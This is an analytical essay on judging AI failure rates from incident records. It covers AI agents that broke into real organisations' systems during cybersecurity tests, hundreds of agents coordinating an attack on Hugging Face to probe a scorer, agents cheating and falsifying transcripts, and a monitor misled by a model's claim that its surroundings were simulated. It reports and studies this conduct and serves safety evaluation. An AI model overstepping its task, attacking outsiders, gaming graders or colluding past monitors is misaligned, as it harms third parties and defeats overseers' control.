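| July 30 | Anthropic | April onwards | 6 runs in 3 incidents | A partner's environment was open by mistake |
| August 4 | AISI | July 25–28 | 10 runs | AISI allowed it |
| September 9 | Anthropic | January | 1 run | The same partner's environment was open by mistake |

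OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models got into the real systems of several organisations. The most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The public heard of the attacks in a different order from the one in which they happened. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its old transcripts on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement. The oldest breach it found was from January. A monthly count of announcements would show a sudden outbreak in the summer, partly because companies had started looking. AISI found its own case separately on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

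### What earlier assessments had covered

Anthropic's and AISI's descriptions of these incidents don't cite any earlier estimate of how often an agent would attack outsiders during a test. The breaches therefore contradict assumptions about the tests more than they contradict any published estimate.

AISI had assumed that agents could safely have open internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, it judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI's earlier *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. That improvement was a reason to expect more damage from a breach,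 but the evaluation did not measure how likely a model was to commit one.

Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in its reports on earlier models. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The breaches don't clearly count against that claim, since Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

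An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside system in January, but nobody knew this when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the model in March. The breach shows that evaluators can go more than half a year without learning of a serious incident in their own transcripts. It does not refute METR's argument from weeks of public use without a major incident, because it involved an unreleased version in a test.

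### Rates from 0.004% to 82%

| Record | Share of runs | Internet access | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, several Claude models | 6 of 141,006, or 0.004% | Open by mistake in some runs | Getting into an outside organisation's systems |
| AISI's test, seven models | 10 of 122, or 8% | Open on purpose | Unsanctioned action against outsiders, successful or not |
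| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43, or 21% | Open on purpose | Unsanctioned action against outsiders, successful or not |
| Anthropic's later simulation, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | Simulated | At least one severely harmful action |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's first one. Yet the two could reflect exactly the same tendency to attack. Suppose an agent attacks outsiders in 1 run out of 10 when it can reach the internet and cannot finish its task. If the internet is open in 1 run out of 100, and the task is blocked in 1 out of 20 of those, the overall rate is

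0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005

or 5 per 100,000, close to Anthropic's figure. An evaluator who opened the internet in every run and set only blocked tasks would see 10%, close to AISI's. The first three factors in the real cases are unknown, so nobody can convert one rate into the other.

The number of attacks also depends on which models were tested. Mythos 5 attacked in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If AISI had used only Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same rate would have produced about 26 attacks. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to attack and the runs were independent, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would occur only about 2% of the time. Even so, 9 attacks in 43 runs are compatible with a rate from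 about 11% to 35%.

Different definitions widen the gap further. Anthropic's first count covers runs in which a model got into an outside system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. If AISI had used Anthropic's definition, its share would probably have been much lower. Runs also differ in how much opportunity they give an agent to go wrong. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which allows many more chances for failure than a short exercise does.

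The 82% comes from a simulation that Anthropic built after the incidents. Each task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and a second AI system simulated the environment and tried to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that a fixed environment would probably give lower rates. With 150 runs, the sampling error is about six percentage points, but that figure does not account for these differences from real use.

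Another problem with the simulation is that Mythos 5 correctly treated everything around it as simulated in 76% of the harmful runs, and the people as bots or actors in the other 24%. It might behave differently if it believed that it was dealing with real people, although the original incident gives little reason to expect it to behave better.

Comparisons between models within the simulation are more reliable than the rates themselves, since every model faced the same auditor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, two newer models, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Apart from Mythos 5, the older models ranged from 12% to 39%. Opus 4.7 did so in only 22%, yet it accounted for more of the real breaching runs than any other Claude model.

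### Six runs and one misunderstanding

All four Opus 4.7 runs came from the same exercise. Irregular, the company that built it, had given the fictional target the same name as a real organisation, and the misconfiguration made that organisation's website reachable. Each time, the model failed to solve the exercise as intended, came across the real organisation and mistook it for the target.

Somebody chose the unlucky name once, when writing the exercise, and every run then used it. The runs may also have affected one another, because Opus 4.7 found traces in the real system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. The four runs are evidence of how the model reacts to that situation, but they count as only one case in estimating how often such situations arise.

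If six breaches were scattered at random over, say, 40 equally used exercises, the chance of at least four falling in the same exercise would be about 1 in 4,400. An evaluator could therefore reject independence from the counts, without knowing about the name.

The other two incidents in the first search involved different exercises and models, but they depended on the same misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access. The table shows how uncertainty grows as evaluators group the failures by cause. Each range assumes the units in its row are independent.

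| Unit | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incident | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Misunderstanding with a partner | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |

The upper end of the first range is about six times the lower end, compared with about 220 times in the last row. Someone predicting next year's breaches needs the last row, because the main uncertainty is whether another partner's environment will turn out to be open. If one does, there could be several breaches or several hundred, depending on how often Anthropic runs the exercises in it. More runs in the same environments would narrow the first range but wouldn't help predict whether another partner's environment is open.

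AISI's ten runs are also connected. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. The range of 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 is too narrow because it treats 43 connected runs as independent trials.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

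The Hugging Face attack is an extreme case of failures that depend on one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR over six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by agents, and about 1,300 transcripts.

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found that they could leave messages for other agents. More than 50 agents joined within hours of the first message on the main message board, and about 1,200 eventually took part. By July 11, roughly 700 agents, most of those then active, were attacking Hugging Face.

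The agents' main goal seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but believed the scorer would check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. So hundreds of agents acted on the same mistaken belief, which they had picked up from a published paper about the tasks and passed on to one another.

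A single agent also directed much of the work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its assignments on. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

To estimate the risk of agents attacking an outside company, safety staff would need to know how often agents start to coordinate and how many join once they do. It would be a mistake to treat 700 divided by the number of agents as the probability that an agent attacks, because an average would hide how unevenly the failures occur, as it would for an assistant that fails in bursts.

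The agent that started the board wasn't solely to blame for the attack either. Agents had set up another board about five hours earlier, though they used it much less. Some form of coordination would probably have developed anyway, because many agents shared a channel and had the same unsolvable problem.

These numbers have their own uncertainties. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these readers as often unreliable. The data left out a small share of the activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what they note.

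### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On July 30, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) The models had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". If this explanation were right, the breaches would have had one main cause, and sealing the environments would have fixed it.

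In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment covered both in detail, under the names "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written.

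The main evidence comes from replaying the incidents with changes. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the original had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet in its written reasoning.

The researchers then tested whether a mistaken belief had caused the attack. They restarted Mythos 5 shortly before it committed to the attack and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made attacks less frequent. Mythos 5 stopped pursuing its original route only after an unambiguous statement that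 the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the organisation was real but wrongly assumed that access was permitted. Further evidence that the organisation was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of replays to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

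The third model, an unreleased research model, had recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Failures within a single run can therefore depend on one another as much as failures in different runs.

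The fourth incident fits the pattern less well. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic considers this case the least worrying, though it has studied the case less closely than the others.

One misconfiguration therefore exposed several different errors of reasoning. The labels "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are broad enough that one or the other would probably fit most cases in which a persistent agent goes too far. The replays are stronger evidence than the labels, because different changes stopped different models. But most replays began partway through a run in which the model had already misbehaved, and AI graders scored the results.

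Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The omission may help explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, but Anthropic found no single root cause. It also admits that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

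### What the transcript searches could find

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering material for METR. Reading the original 141,006 runs more closely would not have uncovered the incident, because it was not among them.

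The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Dividing the seven breaching runs by 481 million gives about 1.5 per 100 million, which is 2,900 times lower than the rate from the first search. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts in which a breach was impossible or very unlikely, not because the models had become safer. The wider search is good evidence of how many serious breaches occurred, but its total is a poor measure of how many chances the models had to commit one.

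Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The reviewers may also have known what to look for, and the reviewing model could share a weakness with the models it reviews. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the claim that everything was simulated had misled it. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it was not entirely vulnerable to such reasoning, but it might have missed another case with equally persuasive reasoning.

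Other evaluators have searched as well. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time it disclosed its incident. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but an initial scan missed Anthropic's fourth incident.

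### A one-off or a pattern

Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, and there is a reasonable case for this view. The attack depended on accidentally impossible tasks, an unintended channel between agents, and a group that included an internal model OpenAI describes as highly persistent. When Anthropic built a simplified version of the situation, none of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. But the simulation tested one agent at a time, with notes supposedly left by others, so it could not show what would happen among hundreds of live agents.

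Others see the breaches as a series. The programmer Willison (2026) introduced AISI's disclosure with "It happened again." AISI wrote that the cases together point to "a shift in the risk landscape". OpenAI also had other incidents besides the attack. Wijk and colleagues mention earlier ones in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, both outside the scope of their investigation.

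To choose between the two views, one can look for a single change that would have prevented every case. Anthropic believes that properly sealed environments would have prevented its four incidents. Sealing would not have prevented AISI's, where the internet was open on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

Removing impossible tasks would have addressed more of the cases. Most of the OpenAI agents that turned to cheating had impossible tasks. Two of Anthropic's models had lost access to their targets, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a clear, penalty-free way to give up, the model quit every time within four turns of losing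 its target. Impossible tasks make breaches more likely, but they are not the whole cause, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The remaining possible shared cause is the agents' tendency to keep going, which also appeared in tests outside these incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues observed similar behaviour in models from several developers, so training at one company cannot account for all of it, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran simulated tasks in software engineering and data work that a model could complete only by testing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs. Anthropic describes it in the text as the model most likely to do so, but the rate in Anthropic's chart is higher for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70%.

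The evidence therefore favours a pattern with several contributing causes. Different organisations made separate mistakes that gave agents a way out, and many of the agents were ready to use it. Evaluators who fix one environment should expect agents to do the same in the next one that leaves an opening. The scale of the Hugging Face attack has no close parallel so far, but small-scale coordination has already happened elsewhere, when AISI's agents reused one another's accounts.

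Most of what is known about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic. In September, it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who could share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers had access to internal systems comparable to employees' access. By early December, METR had not published its findings on the incidents. A separate METR review published on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's August report, without this wider access. An independent investigation could supply figures missing from the public accounts, such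 as how many times Anthropic ran the Opus 4.7 exercise without a breach. Evaluators could then calculate how often the model attacked when it had the opportunity.

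## Whether incident records can show that failures exceed the estimate

For most AI failures, outsiders have no transcripts to search, so they rely on public databases that draw mainly on news reports. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in one of these databases rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Whether such a rise means that failures have exceeded an estimate depends on how incidents were added to the database and how much people were using AI.

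### How entries get into the records

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. Its editors create a numbered entry for each event and attach news reports about it. By the end of July 2026, the entry numbers had reached 1,618. The editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules instead of a fixed definition of an incident. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* attributes this to long-standing disagreement among experts about what counts as artificial intelligence.

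The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,000 entries in late September 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort news events into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Many entries are not failures. Of the first 16 dated September 29, nine were hazards, including a forecast that 11 million Americans would have to change occupations and a bank's warning that Meta's shopping agent could take business from Apple.

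Governments have begun to require reports, but there is no official total to compare with these two. Under the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, which do not have to combine or publish the reports, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days according to a California State Assembly analysis. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 1, 2027.

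The legal definitions are also narrow. According to the National Law Review, California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that no current policy would have required anyone to tell the public or a government about the attack on Hugging Face. She pointed out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that people know of it only because both companies chose to disclose it.

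### One attack in eight entries

An OECD entry about Anthropic shows why the number of entries can't be treated as the number of failures. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, from August 2026, records the publication of a risk report. It meets the OECD's definition of a hazard, but it added to the total because Anthropic had published an assessment of its own models, not because a failure had occurred that day.

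The other entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is dated September but describes breaches between April and July. The OECD had already recorded the same breaches in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated July 30. Someone who assumed the breaches happened in September would conclude that Anthropic's models had broken into three more organisations after the company announced improvements in August.

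The Hugging Face attack appears in at least eight OECD entries.

| Date of entry | What it describes |
|---|---|
| July 21 | The attack |
| July 25 | The attack and the FBI's involvement |
| July 28 | The attack and breaches of four other platforms |
| July 28 | The attack and the breach of a Modal Labs customer |
| August 6 | The attack and how the agents coordinated |
| August 19 | OpenAI's pause after the attack |
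| August 23 | The attack, combined with incidents at Anthropic and Meta |
| September 29 | A lawsuit over the attack |

The OECD's software adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A language model also compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing entries, but it evidently failed to match the two from July 28. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the attack, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Eight entries hardly matter in a total of 17,991, but they would badly distort a count of how often AI agents have attacked other companies.

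### Missing failures and rising attention

Many failures never reach a database because nobody notices them. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models broke into had detected the breaches at the time. Others are known only within the companies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the AI Incident Database's entries as happening before deployment, or about 30 if the database holds 1,618 entries. By contrast, Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents under investigation.

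Incident records are uneven even for failures in public use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on press reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Journalists may also lose interest as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper for insurers that compares incidents with usage, predicts that public attention will inflate the counts and waning interest will reduce them, and suggests that under-reporting probably has a much larger effect than over-counting.

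The first reported case of a failure can raise later counts even if the failure rate stays the same, as when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts. Similarly, accidents in US commercial aviation help predict how many voluntary safety reports follow, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). News coverage per fatal accident also grew between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became rarer.

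Incident counts also depend on where editors search. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked election videos in Kosovo had prompted a search for older cases there. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Atherton's previous roundup (2026) also included many older incidents found in searches of Balkan news sources.

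Definitions and methods also change. The OECD replaced its earlier classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the AI Incident Database's figures for past years keep changing, so two charts may show different totals for the same year.

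A single entry can also stand for one person or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concern individuals, three are safety tests, and three are composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Nearly all of the apparent 5,000-fold increase came from entries that were not about individuals.

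### Twice the reports at half the failure rate

Leaving aside entries that cover many cases, the number of entries is the product of four quantities:

entries = uses × failure rate × share reported × entries per reported failure

Suppose a system has 20 entries one year and 40 the next. The table gives four explanations that fit the increase equally well.

| | Uses | Failures per million uses | Share reported | Entries per reported failure | Entries |
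|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 1 | 20 |
| Second year, if use quadrupled and the system became safer | 400 million | 1 | 10% | 1 | 40 |
| Second year, if the system became more dangerous | 100 million | 4 | 10% | 1 | 40 |
| Second year, if journalists paid more attention | 100 million | 2 | 20% | 1 | 40 |
| Second year, if every report produced a duplicate | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 2 | 40 |

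If use quadrupled, the failure rate halved even though reports doubled and failures rose from 200 to 400. An evaluator who had estimated two failures per million would have been too pessimistic about the second year.

Companies seldom publish the usage figures needed to calculate how often AI fails per use. The OECD instead divides its incident counts by the total number of AI news events. In January, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's data, described this share as stable. By September, the OECD reported on its website that the share had fallen. Neither finding shows that AI has become safer per use. If journalists wrote twice as much about AI investment and products, the share would fall by almost half even if the failure rate stayed the same.

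Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, using surveys and other partial sources where necessary. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no answer. This approach is better than treating a raw count as a trend, but it will leave many questions about rare failures unanswered.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which accompanies its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, is a smaller collection with more detail on each case. It lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have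 fooled a user who looked closely.

The count of 44 depends on how METR searched. METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have contributed no public cases, so the collection cannot show whose agents misbehave most.

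METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would have been less likely to end up in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites the 44 cases as evidence that the attack was not a one-off. They show that agents from more than one developer have broken rules in ordinary tests and in real use. But METR does not give the number of runs in which such behaviour could have occurred, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases.

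On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deep investigation, ideally led by independent researchers. Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether copies of the model colluded. They would then look for the cause in training. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data.

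Public databases cannot support this kind of work because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they depend on voluntary contributions and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Company logs could also supply the missing total number of runs, if companies recorded how many they had checked as well as how many had gone wrong. Even then, the count of failures could be incomplete, as it was when Anthropic's first transcript search missed a breach.

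### Crash reports with mileage

California already requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and its motor vehicle department records the miles those cars drive autonomously. With the mileage, an analyst could tell whether crashes had doubled because the cars had become more dangerous or because they had driven twice as far. Aviation safety experts make the same adjustment by comparing deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database.

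*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the official crash reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. The database had no such incidents in 57% of those months. Abraham, Chen and colleagues concluded that statistical models of such data were inadequate for judging risk, even when corrected for exposure, delay and press attention, and that experts would need to interpret the results.

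One problem was reporting delay, which averaged 170 days. If delays followed an exponential distribution with that average, only about 22% of a quarter's incidents would have been reported by the end of that quarter. A chart's most recent counts would therefore be far too low, and a steady failure rate could look like a recent improvement.

Researchers can sometimes get a similar denominator for AI agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. If the sessions were independent, the sampling error on each figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. Rates may differ in other users' sessions, but these failures were not extremely rare in the sessions studied.

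### What a record can prove without exposure

One verified failure disproves a claim that the failure is impossible, though not a rating of one per million.

A record also gives a lower bound on the number of failures, provided that somebody has checked the entries and removed duplicates. Suppose a database contains 20 distinct, verified failures of the hypothetical assistant. Unreported failures can only increase the total. If the assistant failed at the rated one per million and people had used it fewer than about 11 million times, the chance of 20 or more failures would be less than 1% by the Poisson test. A critic therefore doesn't need to know exactly how many times people used the assistant. If the company has so few customers that they could not have used it 11 million times, even an incomplete record is strong evidence that the failure rate exceeds the estimate.

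The same record cannot show that failures are rarer than estimated. If people had used the assistant a billion times, 20 entries would be far below the 1,000 failures expected, but the other 980 might have gone unreported.

For the most popular products, this kind of lower bound is usually too low to contradict a rating. Atherton's latest batch contains 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. If we estimated that ChatGPT seriously harms one in a million of its billion weekly users each week, we would expect about 13,000 cases in three months, so 11 entries could not show that the estimate was too low.

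A record can also show that a failure has returned after a company declared it fixed. If the company announces a complete repair on March 1 and the updated system fails in the same way on March 10, that one verified case disproves the announcement, however many people use the system. The researcher needs the date of the failure, the version of the system and enough detail to tell that the fault is the same.

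Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's database is organised to make it easy to tell a recurrence from a repeated report. The AI Incident Database groups "variants", later incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first reported case, so a recurrence might not get its own entry. The OECD's software might create a new entry for a late article about the original failure. Researchers therefore have to read the articles and find out when each failure happened.

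## Whether a repair restores the old estimate

After a failure recurs, developers usually look for the cause, fix it and announce that the system is safe again. The evaluators of the hypothetical assistant could return to their rating of one per million if the fix worked, because the old failures came from a system that no longer exists. If the fix didn't work, returning to that rating would mean ignoring their best evidence.

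A repair can only prevent failures that came from the repaired fault. If that fault caused a share s of all failures, and the repair makes it k times rarer, then

new rate = old rate × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a repair makes a fault 100,000 times rarer. If the fault caused 90% of the failures, the overall failure rate falls only tenfold, and if it caused none of them, the rate stays the same.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

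Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and installed 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single dose is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

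In 1983 AECL had assessed the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual faults to estimate the probability of an accident. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. It left out remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Yet the machine relied on software for safety checks that hardware had performed in an earlier model, the Therac-20. If the larger figure was per treatment, and hospitals gave half a million treatments in all (a generous guess), the chance of at least one such error would have been about 1 in 500.

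The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected a faulty switch that sent the computer the position of a turntable, which moved equipment into the beam to spread it to a safe concentration. AECL changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and claimed an improvement "by at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be firm about the exact cause of the accident.

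Four of the six overdoses came after that repair. AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985, and it overdosed one patient that December and another in January 1987. A machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed one patient in March 1986 and another in April. It went back into service after the first overdose because nobody had found an electrical fault, and it overdosed the second patient four days later.

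If hospitals had used the machines equally before and after the repair, and the overall risk had fallen 100,000-fold, the two earlier overdoses would imply about a 1 in 50,000 chance of even one more. AECL's figure may still have been right for the switch, but Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose, so AECL had improved a part that was probably not to blame. In April 1986, AECL found the software error behind the Tyler overdoses, but a different one caused the last overdose, in Yakima.

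AECL also misinformed its customers about earlier accidents. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had itself investigated the Hamilton accident. Hospitals that believed this could not have known how many failures the repair had to account for.

A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to install one. AECL did not do so at the time. Such a device can prevent an overdose even if engineers have misdiagnosed the cause. The Therac-20 contained related software errors, but its hardware interlocks kept them from injuring anyone. Evaluators can therefore give more credit for adding an independent barrier than for repairing a suspected fault.

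### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had a similar problem with a more recent repair. Its cars repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated that about 2,000 vehicles used the system under investigation.

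Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars would stop for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing because the software treated them as obstructing it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

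The fault lay in how two reasonable rules interacted. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from omissions and mishandled conditions in the software's requirements, and seldom from coding errors. Repairs to such faults are hard to judge because the same rules may conflict elsewhere. An update had introduced Waymo's fault, so evaluators cannot assume that a new version only removes problems.

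Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports another citation on December 1, the district's 20th of the school year, which district officials showed to Waymo on December 4. The recall report, filed on December 10, lists no citation after November 14, so Waymo evidently did not attribute the December one to the same fault. The company that made a repair can thus influence which later failures count against it.

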